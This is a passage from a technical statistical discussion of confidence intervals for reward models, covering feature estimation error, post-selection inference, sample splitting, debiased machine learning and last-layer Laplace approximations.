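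The size of the missing term is an assumption here, and a small term would hardly matter. If redrawing the backbone moved the difference by 0.06 instead of 0.3, the standard error would rise only to 0.289 and coverage would be about 94%.

### When the width is right and the centre is wrong

In Pagan's model, every prediction uses the same estimate $\hat\gamma$, so the errors in the generated regressor move together. Repeating the study would give a different $\hat\gamma$ and shift these errors in a different direction, which adds variance. Errors that are independent across observations have a different effect.

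Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, study such errors in regressions on variables that a machine learning model has extracted from text or other unstructured data. In their introductory example, economists measure policy uncertainty each month by the share of newspaper articles that mention it. With a finite number of articles, each month's measurement $\hat t_i$ is the true value $t_i$ plus its own error. Regressing an outcome on $\hat t_i$ instead of $t_i$ shrinks the coefficient towards zero by the factor

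$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat t - t)}.$$

The errors largely cancel when summed over many months, so they add little to the variance of the coefficient, but their squares add up and cause the shrinkage. Battaglia and colleagues let the number of observations $n$ grow while the measurements improve at a matching rate. They define $\kappa$ as the limit of $\sqrt n$ times the average of $1/C_i$, where $C_i$ is the amount of text for observation $i$. For imputed yes-or-no labels, the false-positive rate replaces the average of $1/C_i$. They prove that when $\kappa$ is above zero, the reported standard error is correct in large samples, so the interval has the right width, but the estimate has a bias proportional to $\kappa$, which shifts the interval's centre away from the true value.

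Their first simulation has 25,000 observations and a true coefficient of 2. The explanatory variable is a yes-or-no label that a classifier gets wrong 1.2% of the time. The nominal 95% interval covers the true coefficient only about 5% of the time. The bias is small. If both labels are equally prone to error, the estimates centre on about 1.95. But the standard error is only about 0.014, so the bias is roughly 3.5 standard errors.

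Their second simulation uses a topic model, which summarises each document by the share of its words that belong to each topic. The researchers vary the amount of text in each of the 10,000 documents. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the effect of a topic share on an outcome.

| $\kappa$ | Estimated shares treated as data | Shares and regression estimated jointly | True shares |
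|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 4 | 63.5% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |

The intervals in the first column are about as wide as those computed from the true shares, so the poor coverage can't be detected from their width. Coverage was worse when the estimated share was the outcome rather than the explanatory variable. It was zero for the three larger values of $\kappa$ and 2.5% for the smallest. Battaglia and colleagues put $\kappa$ between 1 and 20 for a few widely used datasets.

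Two applications show the same pattern. One uses a language model to label whether online job postings offer remote work. On 4,050 test postings, it made 39 false positives and 34 false negatives, so it was 98% accurate. Battaglia and colleagues regressed the logarithm of posted wages on this label within each occupation, using about 1.27 million postings from January 2022. Correcting for the bias raised the average absolute coefficient from 0.226 to 0.337, and only 17.3% of the uncorrected coefficients fell inside the corrected 95% intervals.

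The other application relates the sales of 916 firms to how their chief executives spend their time. With the full time-use diaries, $\kappa$ is about 0.44, and the usual method of treating the estimated behaviour as data gives a coefficient of 0.400, close to the 0.402 from joint estimation. With a random tenth of each diary, $\kappa$ rises to 4.26. Joint estimation then gives 0.439, but the usual method gives 0.211 with an interval that includes zero.

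The following table compares missing variance with a shifted centre for any 95% interval based on a normal approximation.

| Missing variance, relative to reported variance | Coverage | Shift of the centre, in standard errors | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 0.5 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 1 | 83% |
| 1 | 83% | 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 67% | 3 | 15% |

In the running example, one standard error is 0.28. If the interval's centre is off from the true difference by that much on average, its coverage is the same as if half the variance were missing. Widening the interval by about 35% would restore 95% coverage, but a fixed bias grows relative to the standard error as more data are collected. With four times the data, the same bias is two standard errors, and the interval would have to be 86% wider for 95% coverage.

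### How far the measurement-error result applies to rewards

Battaglia and colleagues want to estimate the coefficient on a true variable, such as actual remote work. The conclusion is considerably different for a reward model, because it has no true feature vector and its users want the reward, not the coefficients.

Suppose that reward equals a response's true quality on some dimension, and that the backbone's feature equals that quality plus an independent error. Quality and error are both normal across responses, with variances of 1 and 0.25. A linear regression would give the feature a weight of 0.8 instead of 1. This shrinkage biases the coefficient, but it is necessary for predictions to be correct on average. For example, responses with a feature of 2 get a predicted reward of 1.6, which is also their average quality. A logistic regression behaves similarly, though not identically.

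The prediction can still be wrong. If the model scores a new set of responses whose quality has variance 4, the average quality of those with a feature of 2 is 1.88, so the old weight is too small. Even among responses like the original ones, the quality of those with a feature of 2 varies around 1.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The fixed-feature interval shrinks towards 1.6 as comparisons accumulate, so it eventually excludes the true reward for almost every such response.

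The corrections are also hard to apply to reward models. Battaglia and colleagues estimate the bias in the remote-work example from postings that people have labelled by hand, but nobody can label the true value of a neural network feature. Their other correction estimates the measurements and the regression jointly by maximum likelihood, which is closer to training a backbone and head together. But it works in their simulations because the topic model is correctly specified and has relatively few shared parameters.

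### When estimated features can count as known

Economic forecasters often summarise hundreds of data series by a few common factors, which they estimate by principal components and then use in a regression. Bai and Ng showed that, for the regression coefficients, forecasters can ignore the estimation error in these factors if $\sqrt T/N$ tends to zero, where $T$ is the number of time periods and $N$ is the number of series. In their framework, each period's factors are an average over many series, so a large $N$ makes the error in them small. Battaglia and colleagues point out that Bai and Ng's condition corresponds to $\kappa = 0$ in their own theory.

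Ignoring error in the estimated factors requires a much stronger condition for predictions than for coefficients. A prediction's variance has a part of order $1/T$ from the coefficients and a part of order $1/N$ from the factors in the forecast period. The second part is negligible only if $T/N$ tends to zero. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $N = 1{,}000$, $\sqrt T/N$ is 0.1, so intervals for the coefficients may be acceptable, but $T/N$ is 10. If the two parts have similar constants, a nominal 95% interval for the predicted mean that ignores error in the factors covers that mean only about 45% of the time.

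An interval for a reward is an interval for a prediction, so the stricter condition applies. But a reward model has no obvious $N$. The 2,048 features from OPT-1.3B are not 2,048 independent measurements of a few underlying qualities, and the length of the feature vector doesn't measure how accurately the backbone has estimated those features.

Mammen, Rothe and Schienle (2012), in *Nonparametric Regression with Nonparametrically Generated Covariates*, allow both steps to estimate flexible curves instead of a fixed list of parameters, which sounds closer to a neural network. They find that first-step error affects the final curve only through its average over nearby observations. Random errors partly cancel in this average, while a systematic error of the same sign keeps its order of magnitude. This gives some hope that erratic errors in features matter less than consistent ones.

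Their theorem mainly requires that the first step's error shrink quickly and uniformly over all inputs, and that the fitted functions come from a class that is not too complex. For smooth functions of $p$ inputs, the complexity condition requires roughly $p/2$ bounded derivatives. That is reasonable for three or four economic variables, but an input vector of 2,048 numbers would require about 1,024 derivatives. Neural networks may have some other structure that makes their errors manageable, but this theorem does not establish that.

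### Frozen, reused and fine-tuned backbones

When the backbone is pretrained and frozen, the features have no sampling error, so an interval for the projection target has no generated-regressor problem. The interval is only for that backbone's projection target, and a different backbone would have a different target.

The interval becomes unreliable when the features cannot express the true reward. Suppose the true difference is 1.0 and the best linear approximation gives 0.7. With the standard error of 0.283 from the running example, the interval covers the true difference 81% of the time. Coverage falls to 44% with four times the data and to about 1% with sixteen times. None of the variance corrections above would help, because the estimate converges to 0.7 instead of 1.0.

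Economists have studied the same gap for text embeddings, which are feature vectors from pretrained models. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (2026) separates the error due to what the embedding cannot express from the error in estimating the embedding on its original task. It finds that standard inference remains valid with independently pretrained embeddings if the two errors together are small enough. But this result is for double machine learning, which estimates quantities such as the average effect of a price change using equations in which small errors in the control variables cancel to first order. Errors don't cancel this way in the reward of a single response, because any error in its features enters the score directly.

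*Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (2026) suggests a way to gauge how large the inexpressible part might be. It deletes a source of information that the representation does contain, such as images or text, and measures the resulting error. A developer could similarly remove part of the input to a reward model, refit the head and record how much the reward differences change. This would give a plausible size for the bias, though not a bound, since the information the backbone misses may matter more than the information deleted.

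A backbone reused from an earlier reward model adds sampling error from the earlier labels. If the old and new labels are independent, the variance formula applies with $V_g$ from the old data, at least in directions that the old data determined. Pagan's exception also applies, so the ordinary test of whether the features predict the new preferences at all is valid. The formula shows that the earlier estimate of about 1% added variance for the Skywork backbones could fail for a pair with a large $c$, because such a pair depends heavily on details of the backbone that the new head cannot adjust. If the earlier annotators valued different things from the new annotators, the features may be systematically wrong for the new preferences, which shifts the interval's centre as well as affecting its width.

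Fine-tuning the backbone on the same preferences as the head is the hardest case. It should reduce the inexpressible part, because the features can adapt to what annotators care about, but it increases sampling error. Even a low-rank adapter of rank 8 on a single 2,048-by-2,048 weight matrix adds 32,768 parameters, 16 times as many as the head and nearly as many as the training comparisons in Liu, Lu and Sun's application. The joint formula assumes that comparisons far outnumber parameters, so it could not give a reliable standard error there. Early stopping and penalties on large weights reduce the variance but add bias.

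Pagan's exception fails here too. Both his analysis and the measurement-error theory require the feature errors to be independent of the label errors, but a backbone trained on the labels makes them dependent. Even if annotators chose at random, the backbone would learn features that happened to match their choices, and a test on the same comparisons would tend to find that those features predict preferences. Similarly, Battaglia and colleagues note that fine-tuning a classifier on a small validation sample may lower its error rate but introduces a dependence that complicates inference.

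## Can inference be repaired when features and reward come from the same preferences?

The same problem arises in ordinary regression, where researchers often use one dataset both to choose variables and to compute confidence intervals for them. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, observe that classical theory assumes choosing a model is separate from analysing it, which is rarely true in practice. Fine-tuning a backbone and fitting its head on the same preferences also violates this assumption. Several repairs exist for variable selection, but whether they help here depends on how closely learning a feature resembles selecting one.

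### What selection does to an interval

Suppose ten uncorrelated candidate features have nothing to do with what annotators prefer, so every true weight is zero. Each estimated weight is normal with a standard error of 1. An analyst keeps the feature with the largest estimate in absolute value and reports the usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96. That interval contains zero only if all ten estimates lie within 1.96 of zero, which has probability $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. With a hundred candidates, coverage is 0.6%.

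Each of the ten intervals has 95% coverage on its own, but the analyst always reports the one most likely to be wrong. *Inference post region selection* (2025) makes the general point that correct coverage in every candidate model does not guarantee correct coverage after selection, because the selection may favour models whose intervals miss the true value.

Selection also changes the quantity that the interval estimates. Berk and colleagues give the example of a regression predicting who will buy a gadget. Younger people might be less likely to buy it overall but more likely at any given income, so the weight on age changes sign when income enters the model, though neither weight is wrong. Berk and colleagues therefore use the projection target, which is the best linear approximation that the chosen model's variables allow. The alternative target is the chosen variables' weights in the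 full model. *TwinPoSI* (2026) warns that confusing the two kinds of target leads to misleading conclusions.

### Is a learned feature like a selected variable?

In both cases, the labels determine the features, so features that happen to match the noise in those labels have an advantage. A new set of labels would give different features, and therefore a different projection target.

But variable selection picks from a list that exists before anyone sees the labels. With ten candidate features, the analyst can choose from only 1,023 non-empty subsets. Training a backbone constructs features from a continuous range of possibilities, and the result also depends on the starting weights, the order of the data and when training stops.

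Reward modelling involves some ordinary selection. A developer may try five frozen backbones and keep the one that best predicts preferences, or choose a layer or a number of training passes the same way. A frozen backbone avoids the selection problem only if nobody used these preferences to choose it. Berk and colleagues note that, with fixed predictors, inference stays valid if selection ignores the response, here the preference labels. A developer could therefore drop near-duplicate features, or continue pretraining on the unlabelled prompts and responses, without invalidating an interval for the projection target.

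### Widening the interval to cover every choice

Berk and colleagues widen the interval enough to protect against any selection rule. Let $t_{j\cdot M}$ be the error in the estimated weight of feature $j$ in model $M$, divided by its standard error. Whichever model the analyst picks, the largest $|t_{j\cdot M}|$ in it cannot exceed the largest across all models. So they find the constant $K$ that satisfies

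$$P\Big(\max_{M}\max_{j\in M}|t_{j\cdot M}| \le K\Big) = 0.95$$

and use $K$ in place of 1.96. They call the inequality behind this a triviality, but it means that the analyst need not describe the selection rule, or even have one.

In the example with ten uncorrelated features, $K$ is 2.80, so the interval is 43% wider. Correlation makes $K$ larger because a feature's weight then differs from model to model, and ten features have 5,120 such weights in total. With 2,048 features, $K$ lies between 4.2, its value for uncorrelated features, and 46, the value that protects every linear combination at once. If the rule is unknown, all of this protection is necessary, because the analyst may have picked the most significant weight.

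This works well for a short list of frozen backbones. Allowing for five raises the constant for one reward difference to at most 2.58, which widens the interval by at most 31%. If the standard errors are right, the interval then covers the projection target of whichever backbone the developer picked.

Berk and colleagues' method doesn't give useful intervals for a fine-tuned backbone. It requires a fixed set of candidate variables, which span a limited number of dimensions. For a network that can fit any pattern of choices, the only limit is the number of comparisons. With the roughly 33,800 training comparisons in Liu, Lu and Sun's application, the same calculation in a normal linear model gives a constant of about 185, which makes the interval 94 times as wide as the usual one. Binary choices also violate the assumption of normal errors with constant variance, but that is a smaller obstacle.

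### Conditioning on what was selected

A less conservative approach is to calculate how the estimate would vary across only those datasets that lead to the same selection. In *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013), Lee and colleagues did this for the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets some weights exactly to zero. The datasets for which the lasso keeps a given set of variables, with given signs, form a region with flat sides, $\{y : Ay \le b\}$. Within that region, and with the rest of the data held fixed, an estimated weight follows a normal distribution with its ends cut off. The analyst can compute the cut-off points and use them to find which true weights are compatible with the estimate.

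Suppose the lasso keeps a feature only if its estimated weight is more than 2 standard errors from zero, and the estimate is 2.5 standard errors above zero. In units of standard errors, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 4.5. Conditioning on the feature's selection gives about −0.4 to 4.3, which includes zero. Conditioning on the sign as well, which is simpler when there are many features, gives −5.0 to 4.3. The lower limit is so far below zero because the estimate is only just above the cut-off. A large negative weight would rarely produce a positive estimate that passed the cut-off, but when it did, the estimate would usually be just above it.

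Intervals this long are a known drawback. In the simulations in *Uniformly valid confidence intervals post-model-selection* (2016), intervals like those of Berk and colleagues had higher coverage than conditional intervals and generally had a shorter median length, even though the conditional method was designed for the selection rule used.

Conditioning could still suit a reward model that selects among frozen features. *Post-selection inference for L1-penalized likelihood models* (2016) extends the method from ordinary regression to models fitted by penalised likelihood, such as a reward head with a lasso penalty.

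Gradient training of a backbone does not meet the main requirement, a selection event that the analyst can write down and that many datasets share. No known formula describes the sets of labels that would lead training to a given backbone. Even with such a formula, almost any change in the labels would slightly change the learned weights, so conditioning on the exact backbone could fix every label and leave no variation from which to compute an interval.

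### Why resampling is not a general way out

Leeb and Pötscher (2006) show in *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?* that the distribution of the whole procedure of selection and fitting cannot be estimated reliably, even in a linear regression with normal errors. Repeating both steps on resampled data, for instance, is therefore not a reliable way to avoid the algebra.

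In the main case, the analyst drops variables one at a time until a test finds one significant, then estimates the remaining weights. For any fixed true weights, an estimate of the resulting distribution can converge to the correct one as the data grow. But at every sample size, for some true weights the estimate has a substantial chance of a large error. These weights lie within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of one another, so the problem arises when an effect is about as large as its standard error and the test could go either way. The result also holds for selection by Akaike's information criterion, a standard score that trades off fit against the number of variables, and for every kind of resampling.

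Leeb and Pötscher prove the same for linear predictors, the closest analogue in their paper to the reward of a response. Their theorems do not cover neural networks, but learning features is a far more complicated form of selection and is probably no easier to handle. The theorems also do not rule out valid intervals. Berk and colleagues construct valid intervals without estimating the distribution, though these intervals are wider.

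### Splitting the preferences

The simplest repair is to learn the features and fit the reward head on different data. Rinaldo, Wasserman and G'Sell analysed this old idea in 2019 without assuming that the regression model is correct. For a reward model, a developer would train the backbone on a random half of the preferences, freeze it, and fit a new head on the other half. The labels in the second half had no influence on the features, so the features can be treated as known and the fixed-feature theory applies. This is true however the backbone was trained, even if training found a poor solution.

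Pairs from the same PRISM participant are not independent, so the split should put all of a participant's pairs in the same half.

Splitting the data in half makes the standard error 41% larger. In the ten-feature example, using the constant 2.80 widens the interval by almost exactly as much. With more candidate features, splitting gives the shorter interval, because the widening it causes does not grow with the number of candidates. Splitting also leaves the backbone half as many preferences to learn from, and may leave the head with too few. In Liu, Lu and Sun's application, splitting the 33,800 comparisons would leave about eight per feature, half the ratio that already made the normal approximation doubtful.

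### What the split interval covers

A split gives a valid interval for the projection target of one backbone. For a logistic head, this target is the linear function of the features with the highest expected likelihood. It depends on the pairs in the second half as well as on the features. If the true reward rises with length up to a point and then levels off, a head fitted to short answers has a steeper slope on length than one fitted to long answers, so the two heads have different targets.

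The true reward can differ from the projection target because the features may be unable to express it, however much data trained them, and because the backbone would have come out differently with other labels. In the running example, the reward difference was 0.7, with a variance of 0.08 from the head and another 0.09 from redrawing the backbone's data. Splitting the same data in half would roughly double both variances. The interval becomes −0.08 to 1.48 and covers the projection target 95% of the time. But the target now has a variance of 0.18, so the interval covers the true difference only about 82% of the time, the same as before the split. Splitting removes the bias from reusing labels, but the interval still leaves out the variance from the backbone.

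Once the target is only an approximation, the ordinary variance formula is also wrong. It assumes that a comparison with predicted probability $\tilde p$ has an average squared error of $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$. If the true probability is $p$, the average is

$$p(1-p) + (p-\tilde p)^2.$$

When the head predicts 90% and the truth is 70%, the expected squared error is 0.25, but the ordinary formula assumes 0.09. When the head is underconfident, the formula assumes too much error. The sandwich formula uses the observed errors instead, summed within each annotator if one person's choices are dependent. This correction does not move the centre of the interval closer to the true reward.

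### Correcting an average instead of a single score

Much stronger guarantees are available for averages. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer model A's responses to model B's on 10,000 prompts, and people have labelled a random 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on other data predicts a 60% win rate for A, both on all the prompts and on the labelled ones. But people preferred A on only 55% of the labelled prompts. Subtracting this error of 5 percentage points from the prediction for all the prompts gives a corrected win rate of 55%.

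The correction works however bad the reward model is, and a better model only narrows the interval. If the gaps between labels and predictions have a standard deviation of 0.45, the margin of error is about 2.8 points, compared with 3.1 from the labels alone. The gain is modest because annotators' individual choices are too noisy for any model to predict very well.

Debiased machine learning, also called double machine learning, extends this correction to other averages and to networks trained on the same labels. Let $\delta(x)$ be the difference in reward between the two models on prompt $x$, and suppose we want to estimate its average over prompts. The procedure has four steps.

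1. Divide the comparisons at random into, say, five folds.
2. Train the network on four folds and use it to predict $\hat\delta(x_i)$ for every comparison in the fifth.
3. Correct each prediction with its label $c_i$, which is 1 if the annotator preferred A and 0 otherwise, using $\hat p_i = \sigma(\hat\delta(x_i))$:

$$\hat\delta(x_i) + \frac{c_i - \hat p_i}{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}.$$

4. Repeat until every fold has been the one left out, and average all the corrected values. If the comparisons are independent, the standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by $\sqrt n$.

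Rotating the folds in this way is called cross-fitting. Without it, a network that had memorised its labels would have $\hat p_i \approx c_i$, and every correction would be close to +1 or −1, with the same sign as the prediction. The corrections would then move each prediction further from zero, even when its sign was wrong. Cross-fitting also uses every label for both training and correction, so the final average does not lose half the data.

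The expression in step 3 is an orthogonal score, meaning that small errors in the network change the expression's average roughly in proportion to their square. Suppose the true difference is 1.0 on every prompt. If the network predicts 0.9, the corrected average is 0.998, so an error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.002. If it predicts 0.7, the corrected average is 0.984, so an error of 0.3 shrinks to 0.016.

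For the interval to have correct coverage in large samples, the remaining error must become negligible next to the standard error, which shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Because the remaining error scales with the square of the network's typical error, the network's error must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 comparisons, $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01 and $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, so the network can be far less accurate than the final estimate.

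### Can a neural network learn fast enough?

In *Fisher Random Walk*, Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025) prove that certain networks can meet their version of this requirement. The main condition is that $2\beta > t$, where $\beta$ measures how smooth the true score functions are and $t$ is their effective dimension. For a general function of a 256-number text embedding, $t$ is 256, so $\beta$ would have to exceed 128, which is not credible. But if the score is built in stages from simple functions of a few variables each, $t$ is the dimension of the hardest stage, which could be small. Nobody has established whether human preferences have this structure.

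The theory also describes a network that training may not find. In *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove error bounds for a ranking model that adds a neural network to a fixed strength for each item. They stress that the bounds apply to the network with the highest likelihood, whereas gradient methods typically find only a local optimum. Zhang and colleagues likewise define their estimator as a minimiser of the training loss. Debiasing, however, requires accurate predictions rather than that particular network, and a developer can at least check on held-out labels whether predictions improve as the data grow.

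### Comparing models that never met

The formula in step 3 needs direct comparisons between the two models. Zhang and colleagues extend it to cases where people compared A with B and B with C, but never A with C. They add up the corrections along each path that links the two models, then take a weighted average over all possible paths. The weights come from a random walk that moves from one model to the next with probability proportional to the Fisher information in their comparisons, $p(1-p)$.

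The variance behaves like resistance in an electrical circuit. If each pair of models has the same number of equally informative comparisons, and comparing A and C directly has a variance of 1, then comparing them through B has a variance of 2. Combining both estimates gives a variance of 2/3, like resistors in parallel. Zhang and colleagues use this analogy to compute one weight function per model instead of one per pair.

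Their simulations used 20, 50 or 80 items, networks with ten hidden layers, and three folds. The harder setting had 50 inputs and a nonlinear score. Coverage of the nominal 95% intervals was close to 95% throughout. This is the most direct evidence that valid inference can follow feature learning on the same preferences. But each setting had only 100 rounds, so a method with exact coverage could easily show coverage anywhere from 91% to 99%. The score also depended on the 50 inputs only through a single weighted sum, which made it much easier to learn than a general function of 50 inputs.

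Zhang and colleagues also compared five language models on 500 medical and biological questions, with GPT-4 choosing the better answer. GPT-4o beat the other four in all five subjects. GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 differed significantly only in college medicine. When they kept only five of the ten pairs of models, arranged in a ring, fewer differences were significant, as the circuit analogy predicts. If all comparisons were equally informative, the part of the variance due to label noise would be two to three times as large in the ring.

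These intervals may be too narrow for claims about a subject in general. The variance formula assumes a fresh prompt for every comparison, but the experiment repeated each question 100 times for each pair of models. The full dataset has 500,000 comparisons but only 500 different questions. Repeating questions reduces the noise in the judgments but doesn't show how the models would do on other questions.

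The same paper reweights prompts from one subject to estimate results for another. Reweighted clinical-knowledge questions gave results close to those for college medicine, which has overlapping questions, but not to those for medical genetics.

### Rankings that do not assume Bradley–Terry

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that Bradley–Terry holds. It estimates the probability of each possible judgment for each pair of models, given the prompt, and defines a ranking score as the average of a known function of these probabilities. The score can be the Borda score, which is a model's average chance of beating the others, or rank centrality, which resembles Google's PageRank. The paper also defines a Bradley–Terry score as a projection, so it has a meaning even when the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong.

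People rarely label every pair of models on every prompt, so the correction gives more weight to labels from pairs that had a low chance of being labelled. If the developer doesn't know these chances, a second model has to estimate them. The theory then requires the product of this model's error and the preference model's error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, in addition to the requirement on the preference model alone. For Borda scores with known chances, the remaining bias is zero because the score is a linear function of the preference probabilities.

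Frauen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic preferences with known scores. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals over 100 runs, with and without the correction.

| Score | Correction | 1,000 prompts | 2,000 prompts | 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No | 17% | 20% | 15% |
| Borda | Yes | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Bradley–Terry | No | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Bradley–Terry | Yes | 90% | 85% | 90% |
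| Rank centrality | No | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| Rank centrality | Yes | 91% | 95% | 95% |

The uncorrected intervals fail badly, and more data does not help. Coverage of the corrected intervals is mostly close to 95%, but it is too low for the Bradley–Terry score, and at 2,000 prompts the gap is larger than chance would explain. This is probably because the score uses log odds, which change steeply when a probability is near 0 or 1, so prediction errors have larger second-order effects. The predictions came from boosted decision trees with five input variables, so the experiment supports the correction but provides little evidence about fine-tuned language models.

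On 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models, the uncorrected intervals shrank to almost zero width. Corrected and uncorrected scores were fairly similar, so someone looking only at the scores would not have noticed the problem. Coverage cannot be measured on these prompts because the true scores are unknown.

The method can also use a reward model without relying on that model's own intervals. Frauen and colleagues add an automated judge's prediction to the inputs of the preference model. In their simulations, better judges reduced the error. Under their theory, the intervals remain valid even with a poor judge, because the preference model can learn to give the judge's prediction no weight. A reward model could serve as the judge, as long as it was not trained on the labels used for the correction.

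The corrections become unstable when some pairs have very little chance of being labelled. They also cannot remove the bias that arises when people's opinions affect whether they submit a judgment.

### Why one response is harder than an average

The correction for a single comparison is very noisy. If the predicted difference is 0.7, the corrected value is 2.2 when the annotator prefers A and −2.3 when the annotator prefers B. This noise averages out over thousands of prompts, but a single pair of responses has only one label, or more often none, so there is nothing to average. Collecting a thousand labels for that pair would solve the problem, but it would also make the reward model unnecessary for that pair.

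Averages over a narrower group of prompts lie in between. Even with perfect predictions, corrected values have a standard deviation of at least 2, because $p(1-p)$ is never more than 1/4. The 95% margin of error for the average reward difference is therefore at least 0.04 with 10,000 comparisons. It is at least 0.39 for legal questions if only 100 of the comparisons concern them, and at least 1.2 for a topic with ten comparisons. A single new response has no labels, so any interval for it has to rely on assumptions built into the network about similar responses.

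## Does a Laplace approximation on the last layer include uncertainty about the features?

A last-layer Laplace approximation requires the least computation of the ways to get an interval for a new response from a trained reward model. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights of the reward head and keeps the backbone fixed. The method has a Bayesian justification, but its variance is the fixed-feature interval's variance with a prior added, so it also omits the error in the features. Some newer methods try to account for part of that error.

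### From curvature to an interval

Bayesian inference combines a prior over the weights with the likelihood of the observed preferences to give a posterior, which has no simple formula for a logistic model. The Laplace approximation replaces the log posterior with a quadratic that has the same peak and the same curvature at that peak, so the approximate posterior is Gaussian. For a reward head with a Gaussian prior of variance $1/\lambda$ on each weight, the procedure has four steps.

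1. Train the reward model, with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on the head.
2. Run the trained backbone over the training pairs and record each feature difference $z_i$ and predicted probability $p_i$.
3. Compute the Hessian of the penalised loss with respect to the head, $H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top + \lambda I$.
4. Invert $H$ and report $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$ as the standard deviation of a new reward difference.

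*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) gives this calculation for the Bradley–Terry model. The sum in step 3 is the Fisher information $J$ of the fixed-feature interval, so when $\lambda$ is small, the Laplace and fixed-feature standard deviations are practically equal. In the running example, with an estimated difference of 0.7, both are 0.283.

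A stronger prior narrows the interval and moves it. Suppose the two head weights in that example are 0.5 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 25$, the standard deviation falls to 0.167, but the prior shrinks the estimated difference from 0.70 to about 0.29. The 95% credible interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.62, which excludes 0.7. In directions where no training pair differs, the standard deviation is the length of $z$ divided by $\sqrt\lambda$.

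$H$ has no entries for the backbone, so last-layer Laplace gives a variance of 0.08 even if redrawing the backbone's training data would add 0.09, as assumed earlier. Ono and colleagues also derive the posterior probability that a reward difference has the wrong sign. In the example, that probability is 0.7% under last-layer Laplace and 4.5% once the missing 0.09 is included.

### Dropping the logistic weights

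Some methods replace $H$ with $M = \sum_i z_i z_i^\top + \lambda I$, which leaves out the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$. Theoretical bounds such as the one by Zhu and colleagues use this matrix with a constant in front that compensates for the missing factors. Without that constant, the square root is not a standard deviation.

Each factor is at most 1/4, so when the prior is weak, $M$ is at least four times $H$ in every direction, and the reported spread is at most half the Laplace spread. An interval that extends 1.96 reported spreads on either side of the estimate therefore has at most 67% coverage, even if the features are known exactly. When 88% of annotators agree on a typical pair, the factor is about 0.1 and coverage is about 47%.

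The running example assumed factors of 0.2, so the unweighted spread is 0.127 instead of 0.283, and the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.95. The two spreads get closer as the prior gets stronger. With one feature whose squared differences sum to 100, the unweighted spread is 46% of the Laplace spread at $\lambda = 1$, 77% at $\lambda = 100$ and 96% at $\lambda = 1{,}000$, where both mostly reflect the prior.

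Rescaling can't fully correct this because the factors differ between comparisons. For example, two features might each separate 100 training pairs by one unit, with annotators splitting evenly on the pairs that differ in the first feature and agreeing 99% of the time on the pairs that differ in the second. With a weak prior, the Laplace standard deviations are then 0.2 and 1.0, while the unweighted version gives 0.1 for both.

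### A score built from last-layer embeddings

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use an unweighted matrix of a slightly different kind. (This is not the Zhang of *Fisher Random Walk*.) They sum over the feature vectors $e$ of individual responses instead of over differences:

$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M_D^{-1}e(x,y)}, \qquad M_D = \lambda I + \sum_{i}\left(e_i e_i^\top + e_i' e_i'^\top\right).$$

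A comparison then counts as information about whatever its two responses have in common, although it provides no such information. In the earlier example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) and $\lambda = 0.01$, the square root for a single response was about 10. With $M_D$ it is about 1 and stays near 1 as $\lambda$ shrinks.

Zhang and colleagues' derivation does consider the backbone. For an infinitely wide network, they write the true reward as a linear function of the learned features plus a term for the distance between the backbone's initial and ideal parameters. They bound this second term by a constant, then drop the constant because it doesn't affect comparisons between responses. But the error that the constant bounds varies with the prompt and response, so leaving that error out discards the differences in feature error that a developer would want to know about.

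The multiplier $b$ doesn't restore coverage either. In theory the desired confidence level determines $b$, but Zhang and colleagues tuned it. They chose $b^2$ from 1, 5, 10 and 15, looking for the value that kept uncertainty stable late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts, so the resulting penalty has no stated coverage.

### Translating backbone uncertainty into the head

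Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) try to include the earlier layers more directly in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*. They start by approximating the whole trained network as linear in its parameters, so that a small change in any parameter changes the output in proportion to the gradient. The gradient vector for each input consists of the feature vector $\phi(x)$, for the last layer, and $g(x)$, for all earlier parameters. Full Bayesian inference would use both, but $g(x)$ has as many entries as the backbone has parameters.

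Their shortcut is to predict $g(x)$ from $\phi(x)$ by least squares on the training data:

$$\min_A \sum_i \|g(x_i) - A\,\phi(x_i)\|^2.$$

If $g(x) \approx A\phi(x)$, then a change $\delta$ in the backbone moves the output by about $\phi(x)^\top A^\top\delta$. A change of $A^\top\delta$ in the head would have the same effect, so uncertainty about the backbone becomes extra uncertainty about the head. For a regression with noise variance $\tau^2$, the corrected variance is

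$$\phi(x)^\top\left(\frac{1}{\tau^2}\sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top + (I + A^\top A)^{-1}\right)^{-1}\phi(x).$$

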